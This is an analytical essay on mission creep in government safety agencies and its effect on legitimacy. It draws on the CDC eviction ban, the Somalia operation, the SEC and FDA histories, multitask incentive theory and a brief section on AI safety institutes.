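# Mission creep in safety institutions and what it does to legitimacy

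## What mission creep is, and what legitimacy means

Mission creep is the expansion of an institution's work beyond its original purpose without a clear new decision by those entitled to make it. Governments set up safety agencies to prevent a particular harm, such as tainted food, bank failures or epidemics. Critics often accuse these agencies of mission creep because many end up responsible for much more than the harm they started with. How this happens is a separate question from whether it reduces public trust in an agency, especially among people who vote for opposing parties.

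An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a law, a government decision or its founders give it. The mandate of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency of the United States, concerns disease, but in 2020 the agency began to set national policy on rented housing. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress had passed a 120-day ban on evictions from properties with federal support. When that ban ran out in July and Congress did not renew it, the CDC imposed its own, which covered all residential property in the country and carried criminal penalties. The agency reasoned that evicted tenants move, and that some would take the virus to another state. It relied on a 1944 statute that lets health officials make the regulations they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading, by such means as fumigation and pest extermination.

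In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the CDC's eviction ban in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority called the statute "a wafer-thin reed on which to rest such sweeping power" and held that only Congress could continue the policy. Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, read the same statute as plainly authorizing whatever measures an outbreak requires. He cited a 1920 report that New York's health department had forbidden landlords to remove tenants sick with influenza. Most charges of mission creep involve a similar disagreement over whether an agency has strayed from its purpose or pursued it with an unfamiliar tool.

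### Where the phrase comes from

"Mission creep" is a military phrase that dates from 1993. American troops had gone to Somalia late in 1992 to protect relief supplies during a famine, and by July 1993 the *Washington Post* columnist Jim Hoagland was warning of "mission creep" there. *The Effort to Save Somalia*, the official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, traces how the operation changed. By the spring only small pockets of people still needed help to avoid starvation, and in May a United Nations force took over, with the wider task of helping to rebuild the state. On 5 June the militia of the warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed ambushed a Pakistani convoy and killed twenty-four soldiers. The next day the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible. In August the United States sent a task force of 440 to capture Aideed. General Joseph Hoar, who commanded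 American forces in the region, warned in September that without a change of strategy the troops would have to stay indefinitely, with a "potential for additional mission creep". A firefight in Mogadishu on 3 October killed eighteen American soldiers, and US forces left early the next year.

Someone made a decision at each of these steps. The Security Council passed its resolution, the Secretary of Defense approved the task force, and a committee of senior officials in Washington kept the policy under review. But nobody explicitly decided to replace the relief operation with a war against one faction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history describes the committee as making a series of incremental adjustments, and the June resolution as a turning point whose importance no one saw at the time. The definition of mission creep needs the word "clear" because of cases like this one, in which an institution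 gets many approvals but none for the change of purpose.

A year later, reporters were applying the phrase to Haiti. Washington had promised to leave day-to-day policing to the Haitian police, but its troops then took on a police role that the Pentagon defended as essential. The Los Angeles Times' *Haiti Clashes Raise 'Mission Creep' Fear* (1994) explained the term as an "unconscious expansion" of the troops' basic role.

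Writers then applied the term to civilian institutions. In 2001 *Foreign Affairs* published an essay on the World Bank's mission creep by Jessica Einhorn, the bank's former managing director. An article archived by the Global Policy Forum quotes her complaint that the bank had embraced "an unachievable vision" of conquering poverty in place of an "operational mission". William Easterly, a former adviser in the bank's research group, wrote in *The World Bank and Low-Income Countries* that the bank had "a really bad case" of mission creep. He argued that an institution can be held accountable, rewarded for results and penalised for failure, only if it has a definite set of tasks.

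The term now covers government agencies in general. *Mission Creep*, a glossary entry from the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, applies it to agencies whose regulatory activities "grow far beyond the original charter", and blames the growth for higher spending, duplicated effort and unjustified power. A weakness of this usage is that it leaves out who approved the growth, so a task that the legislature debated and voted for counts as creep along with one that officials gave themselves.

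### Four ways in which a mandate widens

Statutory expansion occurs when the legislature votes to widen an institution's mandate. It is not mission creep, even if people think the new law unwise, because the body entitled to make the decision has clearly made it.

Reinterpretation happens when an institution widens its work by reading its existing powers more broadly. It is the central case of mission creep, because the work changes while the words of the law stay the same. The CDC's eviction ban shifted between reinterpretation and authorization by Congress. Until the end of 2020, it rested on the agency's own reading of the 1944 statute. Congress then extended it through January 2021, and from February it rested on the agency's reading again. The ban itself changed little between January and February, so a policy's content is a poor guide to whether it counts as mission creep.

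Some reinterpretation begins outside the institution, when politicians relabel a problem so that it falls within an existing remit. The legal scholar Mailyn Fidler calls one version of this "cybersecuritization". The Berkman Klein Center's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep* (2026) introduces her work, and Bruce Schneier's *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US* (2026) reprints the abstract of her article. She argues that policymakers now present misinformation, children's use of social media and even antitrust as cybersecurity issues. Each then acquires the urgency of a security threat, and the public defers to specialists whose choices it cannot easily follow. Fidler holds that this opacity can erode trust and political legitimacy. Her evidence is a set of legal cases, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports the loss of trust, which she does not measure.

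Political redirection is a change to an institution's work that the government of the day orders without new law, as when the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Whether it is mission creep depends on who set the mandate. If ministers created the institution by their own decision, they may also change its tasks, and doing so is not mission creep. But if a statute sets the tasks, only the legislature may add a new purpose, so it is mission creep for ministers to add one, even if they do it openly.

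A new product or a crisis can also push an agency to widen its mission, but not every crisis does. An outbreak of an unknown virus gives a disease agency more work without changing its purpose. When an emergency does push an agency past its purpose, it explains the step but doesn't authorise it, and somebody still has to vote, reinterpret the agency's mandate or give an order. What happens afterwards is often more telling. *The Legitimacy of the Federal Reserve* (Binder and Skinner, 2023) argues that the American central bank keeps its standing partly because its powers expand in a crisis and then return to their normal size. The CDC, by contrast, extended its eviction ban past three deadlines and, when the ban lapsed on 31 July 2021, reimposed it three days later in slightly narrower form.

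*The concept of function creep* (Koops 2021), which is about computer systems that come to use data for new purposes, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a system's proper activity. Each step looks like more of the same, but the steps add up to a difference in kind. On this account, people who call a change "creep" are also asking for a debate that should have taken place and did not. The distinctions above matter partly because a legislature that votes on a change has had that debate, while an agency that rereads its statute has usually skipped it, though the agency may still be right about the law.

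### Legal authority, democratic authorisation and public belief

"Legitimacy" has several meanings. Binder and Skinner distinguish formal legitimacy, which depends mainly on whether an institution stays within the bounds that an elected body has set, from popular legitimacy, which depends on public support and loyalty. For studying mission creep, it helps to divide formal legitimacy into legal authority and democratic authorisation. An institution has legal authority if its powers, properly interpreted, cover what it is doing, which is a question for judges. It has democratic authorisation if elected representatives actually decided that it should do this, which is a question about history. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an institution has the right to act and should be heeded. Neither a court nor a parliament can settle whether people hold that belief.

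An institution can have any of these without the others. In war, institutions often have legal authority without fresh democratic authorisation. According to *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on Military.com, American operations from Vietnam to Afghanistan grew greatly without new votes in Congress, and each step may have been lawful under an authorisation already in force. So mission creep need not be illegal. Conversely, an eviction ban could be highly popular in a pandemic and still fail in court because, as the Supreme Court majority put it, agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends".

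The Second Bank of the United States, an early attempt at a central bank, had a charter that the courts had upheld, and Congress voted to renew it. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832 on the ground that the bank's powers were "dangerous to the liberties of the people", and the country then had no central bank for more than seventy years. Binder and Skinner conclude that legal authority is necessary for legitimacy but often insufficient, and that an institution without enough public acceptance cannot make up for it with more legal power. The veto may show only what Jackson and his followers thought, since nobody was polling the public in 1832. But the case does show that a court ruling in an institution's favour need not end the argument about whether it should exist.

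Perceived legitimacy also differs from approval of the latest decision. The political scientist David Easton compared it to a reservoir of good will, which repeated mistakes may empty but a single mistake does not. Safety agencies depend on this good will more than most institutions do, because they must often act before anyone knows how large a danger is. Rebecca Bratspies argues in *Regulatory Trust* (2009) that trust in such conditions rests on expertise, stewardship and transparency. She cites organisational research in which people more readily accept decisions that go against them when they trust the institution. A widening mandate strains the expertise behind that trust, because knowing how a virus spreads gives an agency a claim to the public's attention in an epidemic but a much weaker one on rent.

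### Politicisation and capture

Politicisation is the extent to which political values shape an institution's work, or appear to the public to shape it. It can occur even when the institution's mission has not widened. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. Binder and Skinner report that many people saw this as a political judgment, although lending in a crisis is central to the bank's historic role. A mission can also widen without politicisation, as when federal regulators used the 1944 disease statute in 1975 to ban small turtles that carry salmonella. The ban extended disease control into the pet trade, but it is hard to see which party's values were at stake. The two problems tend to occur together when an institution expands into an area where parties already disagree, and that disagreement may do more damage than the distance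 from the original purpose.

Capture by industry is a different complaint from mission creep. It means that an agency has come to put the firms it oversees ahead of the public. A captured agency may stay within its mandate but carry it out weakly. The two complaints can also conflict, since an industry may accuse a regulator of creep when it oversees more of the industry's conduct, and others may accuse it of capture when it holds back.

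### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government technical body, whatever its current name, that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Renan Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three, as of October 2024, as having a mandate limited to the safety of advanced systems and no regulatory powers. Their central activity was safety evaluation, which tests what a system can do in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. They also did research, helped write technical standards and worked with other governments and with companies. Most of this work concerns catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm from causes such as AI-aided biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss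 of control over AI systems. Speech and content policy is a separate field, consisting of rules or pressure about what may be said, shown or generated, and it includes policy on misinformation, bias and hateful material.

The two fields overlap somewhat in the founding texts. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British summit where the institutes began, names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and also mentions cases where advanced AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". An institute that took up disinformation could therefore point to its origins, and its opponents could answer that one clause in a summit declaration is a weak basis for work on speech. Araujo and colleagues report that critics in 2024 also complained that the institutes specialised too narrowly and neglected fairness and bias, and worried that closeness to industry might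 affect their impartiality. An institute that cannot compel anyone has little besides its reputation to rely on when a company or a new government loses interest, so perceived legitimacy matters more to it than to a regulator that can impose fines.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Cross-party trust is trust held by supporters of both main parties. Two numbers measure it, the lower of the two parties' trust shares and the gap between them, because an average can hide a difference between the parties. Suppose 80% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's trust one agency, while 55% of each party's supporters trust a second. Both agencies average 55% across the parties, but the first has a low of 30% and a gap of 50 points. A single election could bring in a government whose voters mostly distrust the first agency.

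Theory gives reasons to expect harm from widening an agency's mission and suggests which agencies it should harm most, but not by how much. The economist Jean Tirole, for example, argues that agencies perform better with a focused mission. Case histories show who decided what and in which order. But agencies tend to widen their work in a crisis, when trust may fall for many other reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the widening caused the fall.

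Surveys can track trust over time and by party, but they often don't show what causes what. Binder and Skinner surveyed 1,603 Americans in 2021 and 2022, while inflation was rising, and found that both confidence in the Federal Reserve and support for giving it a wider role fell. Perhaps people punish a central bank for straying into climate policy or inequality. Or perhaps people who are angry about prices want the bank to focus on prices, so its failure at the core task leads them to dislike the wider role. They also found that supporters of the sitting president were more willing to see the bank take on such subjects, so a wider role could please one party and repel the other while the average hardly changed.

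Experiments can separate these explanations. Researchers randomly assign people to read different accounts of an institution's work, so any difference in trust between the groups comes from the accounts. But reading a paragraph on a screen for a few minutes is a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and an immediate effect may fade within days.

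## Theories of why mandates widen, and tests across many agencies

Most mandates widen without deliberate empire-building. Most commonly, a new problem appears, voters want action, and lawmakers give the job to a body that already has offices, inspectors and lawyers instead of founding a new one. In the United States, Congress has far more often picked an existing body, as the legal scholar Lee (2016) notes in *Beyond Agency Core Mission*.

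The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, shows how far a mandate can widen. Congress founded it in 1934 to protect investors. A year later Congress told it to supervise utility holding companies, with a duty to consumers as well as investors, and in 1940 added investment advisers and funds. Later statutes had the SEC enforce a ban on bribing foreign officials and, in 2010, gave it authority over the ballots on which shareholders vote. Hardly anyone now objects to the 1940 additions, but critics still complain that Congress used a financial agency for foreign-policy ends by giving the SEC the bribery work.

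Efficiency explains some of this. SEC staff already knew about shareholder ballots, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Lee's hypothetical alternative, would have had to learn the subject from scratch. Other motives are less flattering. *The Rise of the Regulators*, a 2024 paper by Vitali and Marsh for the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that rulebooks grow partly because a new rule looks free to a government. Someone else pays to comply with it, while new spending has to survive a budget fight. In *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) argues that handing a problem to an agency also gives ministers an excuse for not dealing with it themselves. He finds it "bizarre" that a country should refuse to put a price on carbon and then ask its central bank to fight climate change.

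### Believers, reputations and blame

Mandates may widen because agency staff want more than the legislature gave them. Topel (2023) develops an economic model of this idea in *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State*. When Congress sets up an agency to reduce a harm such as pollution, the jobs attract people who care about that harm and want more regulation. They write rules and interpret statutes accordingly. Judges and elected overseers know about this bias but can only partly limit it, so the agency still gains from it. In the model, the public ends up with too much regulation on average.

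In this model the excess is largest where oversight is weak and, more surprisingly, where the social problem does least harm. The reason may be that a grave danger calls for strict rules whoever is in charge, while a mild one leaves zealous officials more room to go too far. If so, we would expect mandates to widen at the edges of an agency's work, to cover lesser harms that a neutral official would leave alone. Topel proposes stronger oversight and more precise statutes, which would give courts less reason to defer to an agency's own reading of its powers.

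All this depends on an assumption about who takes the job and what they want. James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), a classic study of government agencies, observed something close to the reverse: the stronger the staff's shared sense of mission, the more they resist tasks that don't fit it. The two views are compatible if believers want more of their own mission and none of anyone else's. Officials at a disease agency would then readily turn to a ban on evictions once they thought evictions spread disease, but would be slow to act if Congress asked them to run a housing programme. On that reading, zealous staff are far more likely to reinterpret their existing mandate than to welcome new duties added by statute.

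Reputation works differently because it gives officials a reason to turn work down as well as to take it on. In *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA's regulation of medicines, Carpenter treats the agency's reputation for competence and vigilance as the main source of its power and one of the ultimate limits on it. That reputation helped the FDA regulate a powerful industry and fend off attempts to curb its authority. Officials who depend on their agency's reputation have reason to claim a task when neglecting it would make them look careless, and to avoid one when they expect to fail in public.

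Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, applied this idea to new technologies, again using the FDA. A regulator is most likely to announce that it already has authority over a new technology when the regulator's reputation is at stake. Maor finds that this tends to happen when the agency receives new information about how serious the harm could be, or when a rival regulator tries to formalise its own authority over the technology or fails to do so when it was officially supposed to. Neither situation involves a vote or a change in the law, so the theory is about how agencies reinterpret their existing authority. It also implies that two agencies with nearly identical statutes could behave quite differently if they had different information about the harm or faced different rivals.

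Critics seem to punish neglect harder than overreach, which strengthens the effect of reputation. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, studied how long two of the FDA's enforcement divisions took to decide on warning letters to companies. Nearly all the criticism of these divisions was for doing too little. When media coverage of the agency's consumer protection work grew more favourable, the divisions took longer to decide, as one would expect if fear of blame had been hurrying them. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the same asymmetry in the approval of new products, where regulators who are vaguely uneasy about a product tend to delay it. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug mostly never find out, so they don't complain to newspapers as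 patients injured by an approved drug can.

This evidence is about how quickly and strictly agencies act within their existing remit. Fear of blame would explain a wider remit only if officials also expected blame for harms the law never assigned to them. Sometimes they surely do, since a public frightened of an epidemic doesn't check which harms an agency is legally responsible for. But none of these studies counted how often fear of blame led an agency to act beyond its remit.

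Once a mandate has widened, there is little pressure to narrow it again. In a Policy Exchange paper, Vitali and Marsh describe a "risk aversion ratchet", in which the public expects government to eliminate risk, new rules are easy to make, and nobody gains from removing old ones. In the foreword, the former Cabinet Secretary Lord Sedwill describes ministers adding a safety margin to what Parliament asked for, regulators adding another to what ministers asked for, and company compliance teams adding one more. Established firms may also come to like rules that keep competitors out. Policy Exchange campaigns for lighter regulation, and the paper's evidence for the ratchet is thin. Vitali and Marsh looked at more than 1,200 new regulations from 2014 to 2024 relating to seven British regulators and found that fewer than two in ten came with an official impact assessment. This suggests that the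 cost of the rules is poorly understood, but it doesn't show whether the regulators had strayed from their purpose.

### What extra tasks cost

A widening mandate matters largely because an agency can't simply add the new work to the old. The standard argument for this is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a principal wants several things done and an agent divides effort among them. The principal can measure some results well and others badly or not at all. Rewarding the measurable task makes the agent work harder on it and draws effort away from everything else. Their leading illustration is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

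In an invented example, an inspector at a safety agency divides the week between searching for unreported hazards, which can't be measured, and processing licence files, which can be counted. Left alone on a fixed salary, the inspector prefers to spend 20 hours on each. If x and y are the hours of searching and filing above or below 20, the inspector's burden from departing from the preferred week is (x² + xy + y²)/36. The xy term makes the tasks compete, because extra filing makes each additional hour of searching more burdensome. An hour of searching is worth 3 to the public and an hour of filing is worth 1.

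The agency now offers a reward of 0.5 for each hour of filing. The inspector adds filing until its marginal cost equals the reward, so (2y + x)/36 = 0.5. Searching earns nothing extra, so its marginal cost must be zero, which gives (2x + y)/36 = 0. The solution is x = −6 and y = 12. The table compares this with a fixed salary and with a penalty of the same size on filing.

| Reward per hour of filing | Hours searching | Hours filing | Value to the public | Private cost | Net value |
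|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 32 | 74 | 3 | 71 |
| −0.5 | 26 | 8 | 86 | 3 | 83 |

With the reward, the inspector works six hours longer and the only figure managers can see rises by 60%, yet the public is worse off. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, if the agency can count filing without error, the best reward equals the value of an hour of filing minus the value of the searching it displaces. Here each extra hour of filing displaces half an hour of searching, which is worth 3 an hour, so the best reward is 1 − (3 × ½) = −0.5, and managers should if anything discourage filing. If searching were worth only 1 an hour, the best reward would be +0.5, so the original scheme would be right. The case against the reward therefore depends on the value of searching, which nobody can measure.

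Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which the agent finds an hour of either task equally tiring. Any reward for the measurable task, however small, then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a flat wage. They suggest that this is why homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing a remodeling job on time, because the builder would hurry and pay less attention to detail. Their other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

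Civil servants rarely earn bonuses, but Tirole, following Wilson, points out that concern for career, image and legacy motivates them in the same way, so a minister's praise or a good headline can serve as a reward. A safety agency's core success is a disaster that doesn't happen, which leaves nothing to count. A newer task that produces visible output may then draw effort away from the older one without anybody ordering it. Tirole calls this "mission substitution" and expects it when an agency's budget doesn't grow with its duties, above all when the new duty matters to politicians who influence its leaders' careers. The multitask model also allows the reverse, since the newer task will be neglected if the founding task is the easier one to count.

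Tirole worries more about accountability. To hold an agency to account, a parliament must decide how to measure each goal and how much weight to give it. The head of an agency with several goals can excuse failure on one as a sacrifice for another, which the head of an agency with a single goal can't do, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the excuse is true. In a 1999 paper with Mathias Dewatripont and Ian Jewitt, Tirole had shown that adding tasks typically reduces an agency's total effort, rather than only shifting effort between tasks. Some goals also conflict directly. Tirole's example is an electricity company told both to sell more power and to advise its customers on using less.

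If the environment ministry, the central bank, the competition authority and the courts all regard the climate as part of their job, it also becomes unclear who is in charge, and "all being accountable may mean that no-one is". Most of these bodies cannot set a carbon price, which Tirole considers the best tool, so they use worse ones. Companies have to guess how each will judge them. Governments gave independent agencies their independence on the understanding that their powers would be limited, so an agency that moves into political territory risks having politicians take that independence away.

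In its 2021 case against German carmakers, for example, the European Commission prosecuted the firms as a cartel for agreeing to fall short of the limits on nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust. Research that Tirole cites found that this collusion harmed society as a whole but benefited car buyers, partly because smaller tanks for the exhaust-cleaning fluid left more room in the boot. So a competition authority, whose job is to protect consumers, punished a cartel that had benefited them, because the environmental authorities had not enforced their own rules. Tirole agrees with the outcome but not with the process that led to it.

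Even so, Tirole would allow a wider mission under certain conditions. Elected representatives should authorise it, which he thinks both sides of the dispute over green central banks can accept. When politics is deadlocked, an unforeseen crisis, such as a banking or sovereign debt crisis, can justify an agency stepping outside its usual role, but climate change and inequality no longer count as unforeseen. Otherwise a wider mission should be a very last resort. The agency also needs an explicit way of weighing the new goal against the old one. The Dutch competition authority had one when it considered an agreement to close coal-fired power stations. It estimated that the agreement would cost consumers 75 million euros a year and that the environmental benefit would be worth 30 million even if emissions really fell, so it ruled against the agreement.

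By these standards, the CDC's eviction ban looks better in 2020 than in August 2021. The emergency was real at first, but a year later Congress had had time to decide and had let the ban lapse.

### The case for breadth

Lee's article is the fullest reply to what it calls the "core mission model", the view that agencies should keep to their main purpose. The model has no basis in law. Statutes seldom name a core mission, and courts ask whether an agency has exceeded its statute, not whether it has departed from its purpose. When the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim of authority over tobacco, it relied on the structure of the legislation. In practice, officials and critics use the idea of a core mission to sort an agency's legal duties into those that count and those that don't. They tend to favour whatever the agency did first, although Congress may have meant all the duties to count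 equally.

Lee accepts that staff with one coherent purpose are better motivated, build up expertise, and don't have to balance conflicting goals. But agencies with a single focus can neglect duties that no one else will perform. The US Forest Service, which Congress set up in 1905, organised itself around a steady supply of timber. Congress later told it to look after wildlife and recreation too. Surveys in the early 1980s found that its employees generally still preferred timber production to environmental protection, and the service was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which depends on old forest. According to the legal scholar Eric Biber, whose research Lee draws on, the bitter conflict that followed between loggers and environmentalists might have been milder if the service had collected that information in time.

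American banking regulators are the more damaging example. Before 2007, Congress had given them authority over consumer credit, but they saw their main purpose as keeping banks sound and gave borrowers little attention. In some areas they also resisted other regulators who tried to step in. The official inquiry into the financial crisis blamed the Federal Reserve for a "pivotal failure to stem the flow of toxic mortgages". An agency can therefore lose standing by refusing to use powers it already has, and a rule against mission creep would not prevent that.

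Lee proposes comparing costs instead of relying on the core mission. Giving a new task to an ill-suited agency makes it harder for that agency to motivate and train its staff and to balance its goals. If another agency takes the task, the two must coordinate and may duplicate each other's work. The better arrangement is the one with lower total costs, which is sometimes a broad agency with a protected unit for the awkward task. Lee says putting the FDA in charge of shareholder ballots would be lawful but "utterly indefensible". Both of the failures Lee examines are known disasters, which may make neglect look more common than it is. Lee grants that a narrow agenda helps to establish an agency's legitimacy, but the final comparison leaves out public trust.

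The history of the Minerals Management Service shows that splitting up tasks can also go wrong. This American agency leased offshore oil and gas fields, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of drilling. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, critics said that these roles conflicted, and the government broke the agency up. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, writes that officials had combined the roles in 1982 because the two bureaux that previously shared them had failed to coordinate. Carrigan attributes the agency's preference for drilling mainly to political pressure and public opinion, which reorganising the agency would not have changed. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, makes the same point with a formal model in which one agency can do better than two when the tasks need close coordination, even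 if competing missions blur its priorities.

Some widening is unavoidable because legislatures write mandates that leave questions open. The SEC's founding statute tells it to do what is "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC must make the first decision about what the public interest adds to the protection of investors, and even a cautious reading is an interpretation. Vague drafting can also give two agencies a claim to the same responsibilities, so that one of them will appear to be exceeding its mandate. Overlap need not lead to conflict. According to one account that Lee cites, the American agencies for environmental protection and workplace safety have shared their overlapping responsibilities quite efficiently.

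### Two tests on American agencies

All these arguments rely on chosen examples, and two studies have tried to do better by comparing many agencies. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) asked whether changing its mission helps an agency survive. Scholars of public administration tend to assume that it does. Organisational ecologists, who study populations of organisations much as biologists study species, expect the opposite, because change takes resources and makes an organisation less reliable for those who depend on it.

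Boin and colleagues followed 142 federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, all of which the government's official manual had listed as independent for at least one year. For each year, they compared an agency's stated purposes with those of the year before and counted additions and removals. They also recorded each act of Congress that changed the agency. Forty-two agencies never altered their mission, and 13 altered it at least 20 times. By the end of 2011, 74 of the 142 no longer existed.

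The results are hazard ratios, which compare the risk of abolition in a given year for agencies with and without some feature. A ratio of 2 means double the risk. After allowing for size, legal origin, governing board, expiry date and other factors, Boin and colleagues found that changing the mission made no detectable difference in itself. Adding purposes made no detectable difference either, although the estimate leaned towards survival. Timing did matter. Agencies that rewrote their mission a year before Congress legislated on them had a hazard ratio of 7.43, and those that did so two years before had a ratio of 4.06. Agencies that changed their mission two years after the legislation had a ratio of 0.12, about an eighth of the usual risk. Boin and colleagues advise agencies to wait for a clear order before changing their mission.

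The study doesn't quite show that Congress abolishes agencies that creep and spares those that wait for a statutory expansion. A changed mission in this study may be a narrower one. An agency counts as having changed its mission early only if Congress later passed a law about it, and Congress may have done so because the agency was already in trouble. That danger may also have prompted the change, if officials rewrote the mission in the hope of saving the agency. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political support, which could explain both the change and the abolition. Early changes were also rare, at about 1% of some 4,900 yearly observations, so the ratio of 7.43 is a rough figure, and its direction is more reliable than its size.

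Carrigan's study compares the performance of 144 federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored almost every federal programme from 0 to 100 on how well it met its goals. Carrigan averaged the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency, weighting each by its funding, and identified the 38 agencies that ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. These multiple-purpose regulators averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the other agencies. The gap was about 9.5 points after controlling for funding and department, and about the same after controlling for an estimate of each agency's political leaning instead of its department.

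The mixed agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2. If these agencies had been moving effort from one job to another, one side of their work should have done well at the other's expense. The pattern looks more like the general loss of effort in Tirole's work with Dewatripont and Jewitt, or like plain confusion. Federal staff surveys provide some evidence of confusion, since 29% of employees in the mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against 32% elsewhere. But this difference explained only part of the gap in performance.

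Combining different kinds of work did not always hurt performance. When Carrigan repeated the test for agencies that mixed other kinds of programme, such as grants, loans or research, with different work, only those that provided services directly performed clearly worse. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a later article in the *Public Administration Review*, found that agencies with more programmes did perform worse, but largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. By that account, a safety agency should worry less about how many duties it has than about having to promote the industry it polices.

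These scores came from President George W. Bush's budget office, and agencies with a more conservative reputation received higher marks. A difference in leaning about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to an 11-point difference in score, more than the penalty for mixing missions. Carrigan's controls account for this bias to the extent that the estimates of leaning are accurate. They account less well for the possibility that legislatures give mixed mandates to agencies whose problems were harder to begin with. The comparison covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether an agency got worse after its mandate widened.

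Neither study has direct evidence on legitimacy, because neither surveyed the public. Politicians decide whether to abolish an agency, and programme scores reflect the opinions of budget officials. An agency may survive for decades because an industry or a congressional committee values it, even if most citizens distrust it or have never heard of it. A well-regarded agency may close because its job is done. The survival study also excludes bureaux inside cabinet departments, such as the FDA and the CDC. Large, familiar safety agencies like these seldom face abolition anyway. If their standing falls, the loss is more likely to show up as ignored advice or a smaller budget.

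Boin and colleagues found that their results held after they allowed for an unfriendly president or congressional majority, and Carrigan allowed for each agency's political leaning. But neither study has data on how each party's voters regarded an agency. The data therefore cannot distinguish an agency that pleased one party's voters and alienated the other's from one that both sides mildly approved of, if Congress kept both open and the budget office gave them the same score.

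## Case histories of food and drug regulators

Studies that compare many agencies show how often missions change but rarely who decided to change them. To learn that, one has to follow a single agency through its decisions. The FDA is a good choice because its remit has been growing for 120 years. Congress voted for nearly all of the large additions, and several of the exceptions are well documented because they ended in court.

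### Growth by statute

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, after journalists and government chemists exposed adulterated food and worthless medicines. The law was five pages long, according to Noah's *The Little Agency That Could* (2008), a critical article on how the FDA uses its powers. Officials could act only against goods already on the market. By 2008 the main statute filled 230 pages of the federal code. The table gives the main steps, mostly from the FDA's summary of the laws it enforces.

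| Year | Harm behind the change | Main powers added | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Adulterated food, worthless medicines | Action against adulterated or mislabelled goods in interstate trade | Congress |
| 1938 | A toxic medicine that killed 107 people | Evidence of safety for new drugs, food standards, factory inspections, oversight of cosmetics and medical devices | Congress |
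| 1962 | Birth defects from thalidomide, mainly in Europe | Proof that drugs work, stricter safety rules | Congress |
| 1976 | Faulty medical devices, blamed for 10,000 injuries, including 731 deaths | Safety and effectiveness safeguards for new devices | Congress |
| 2009 | Disease and death from smoking | Control over the making, distribution and marketing of tobacco | Congress |

The 1938 Act followed a disaster that officials had little power to prevent. A Tennessee company had dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety, and no law required a test. Officials could seize the stock only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it didn't.

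The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market with the powers it already had. In 1962 Congress tightened the safety rules anyway, and it also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, which had not been the problem with thalidomide. The FDA's scientists now had to judge medical benefit as well as safety, and in the 1970s the agency took hundreds of drugs off the market because they did not deliver the benefits their makers promised. *The Vital Mission of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a policy brief sympathetic to the agency, reports a preliminary estimate that this may have saved tens of thousands of lives. The agency's purpose widened a great deal in 1962, but this was statutory expansion and not mission creep, because Congress made the change.

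Some changes came from the executive branch rather than Congress. In 1972 it moved the regulation of biological products, such as vaccines, from the National Institutes of Health to the FDA. FDA product histories list the transfer among the agency's milestones. The government already regulated these products, so the decision only changed which officials were responsible.

### Powers that came before the vote

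Statutes don't account for everything the FDA does. In the early 1970s its chief counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, argued that officials should treat the 1938 Act as a constitution. The agency could then do whatever was needed to protect public health, unless Congress had forbidden it. Paul Rogers, a congressman who helped design the 1976 device law, wanted the reverse. He explained that Congress had made that law so specific to stop agencies from going off on "bureaucratic binges pursuing bureaucratic whims".

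Noah describes several powers that the FDA acquired in Hutt's spirit. Congress had not authorised it to order recalls of most products, so officials asked companies to recall them voluntarily. Companies usually agreed, since they could otherwise expect a seizure, an injunction or bad publicity. The FDA generally resisted proposals to write a recall power into law. One commentator Noah cites thought the agency feared that Congress would attach slow procedures.

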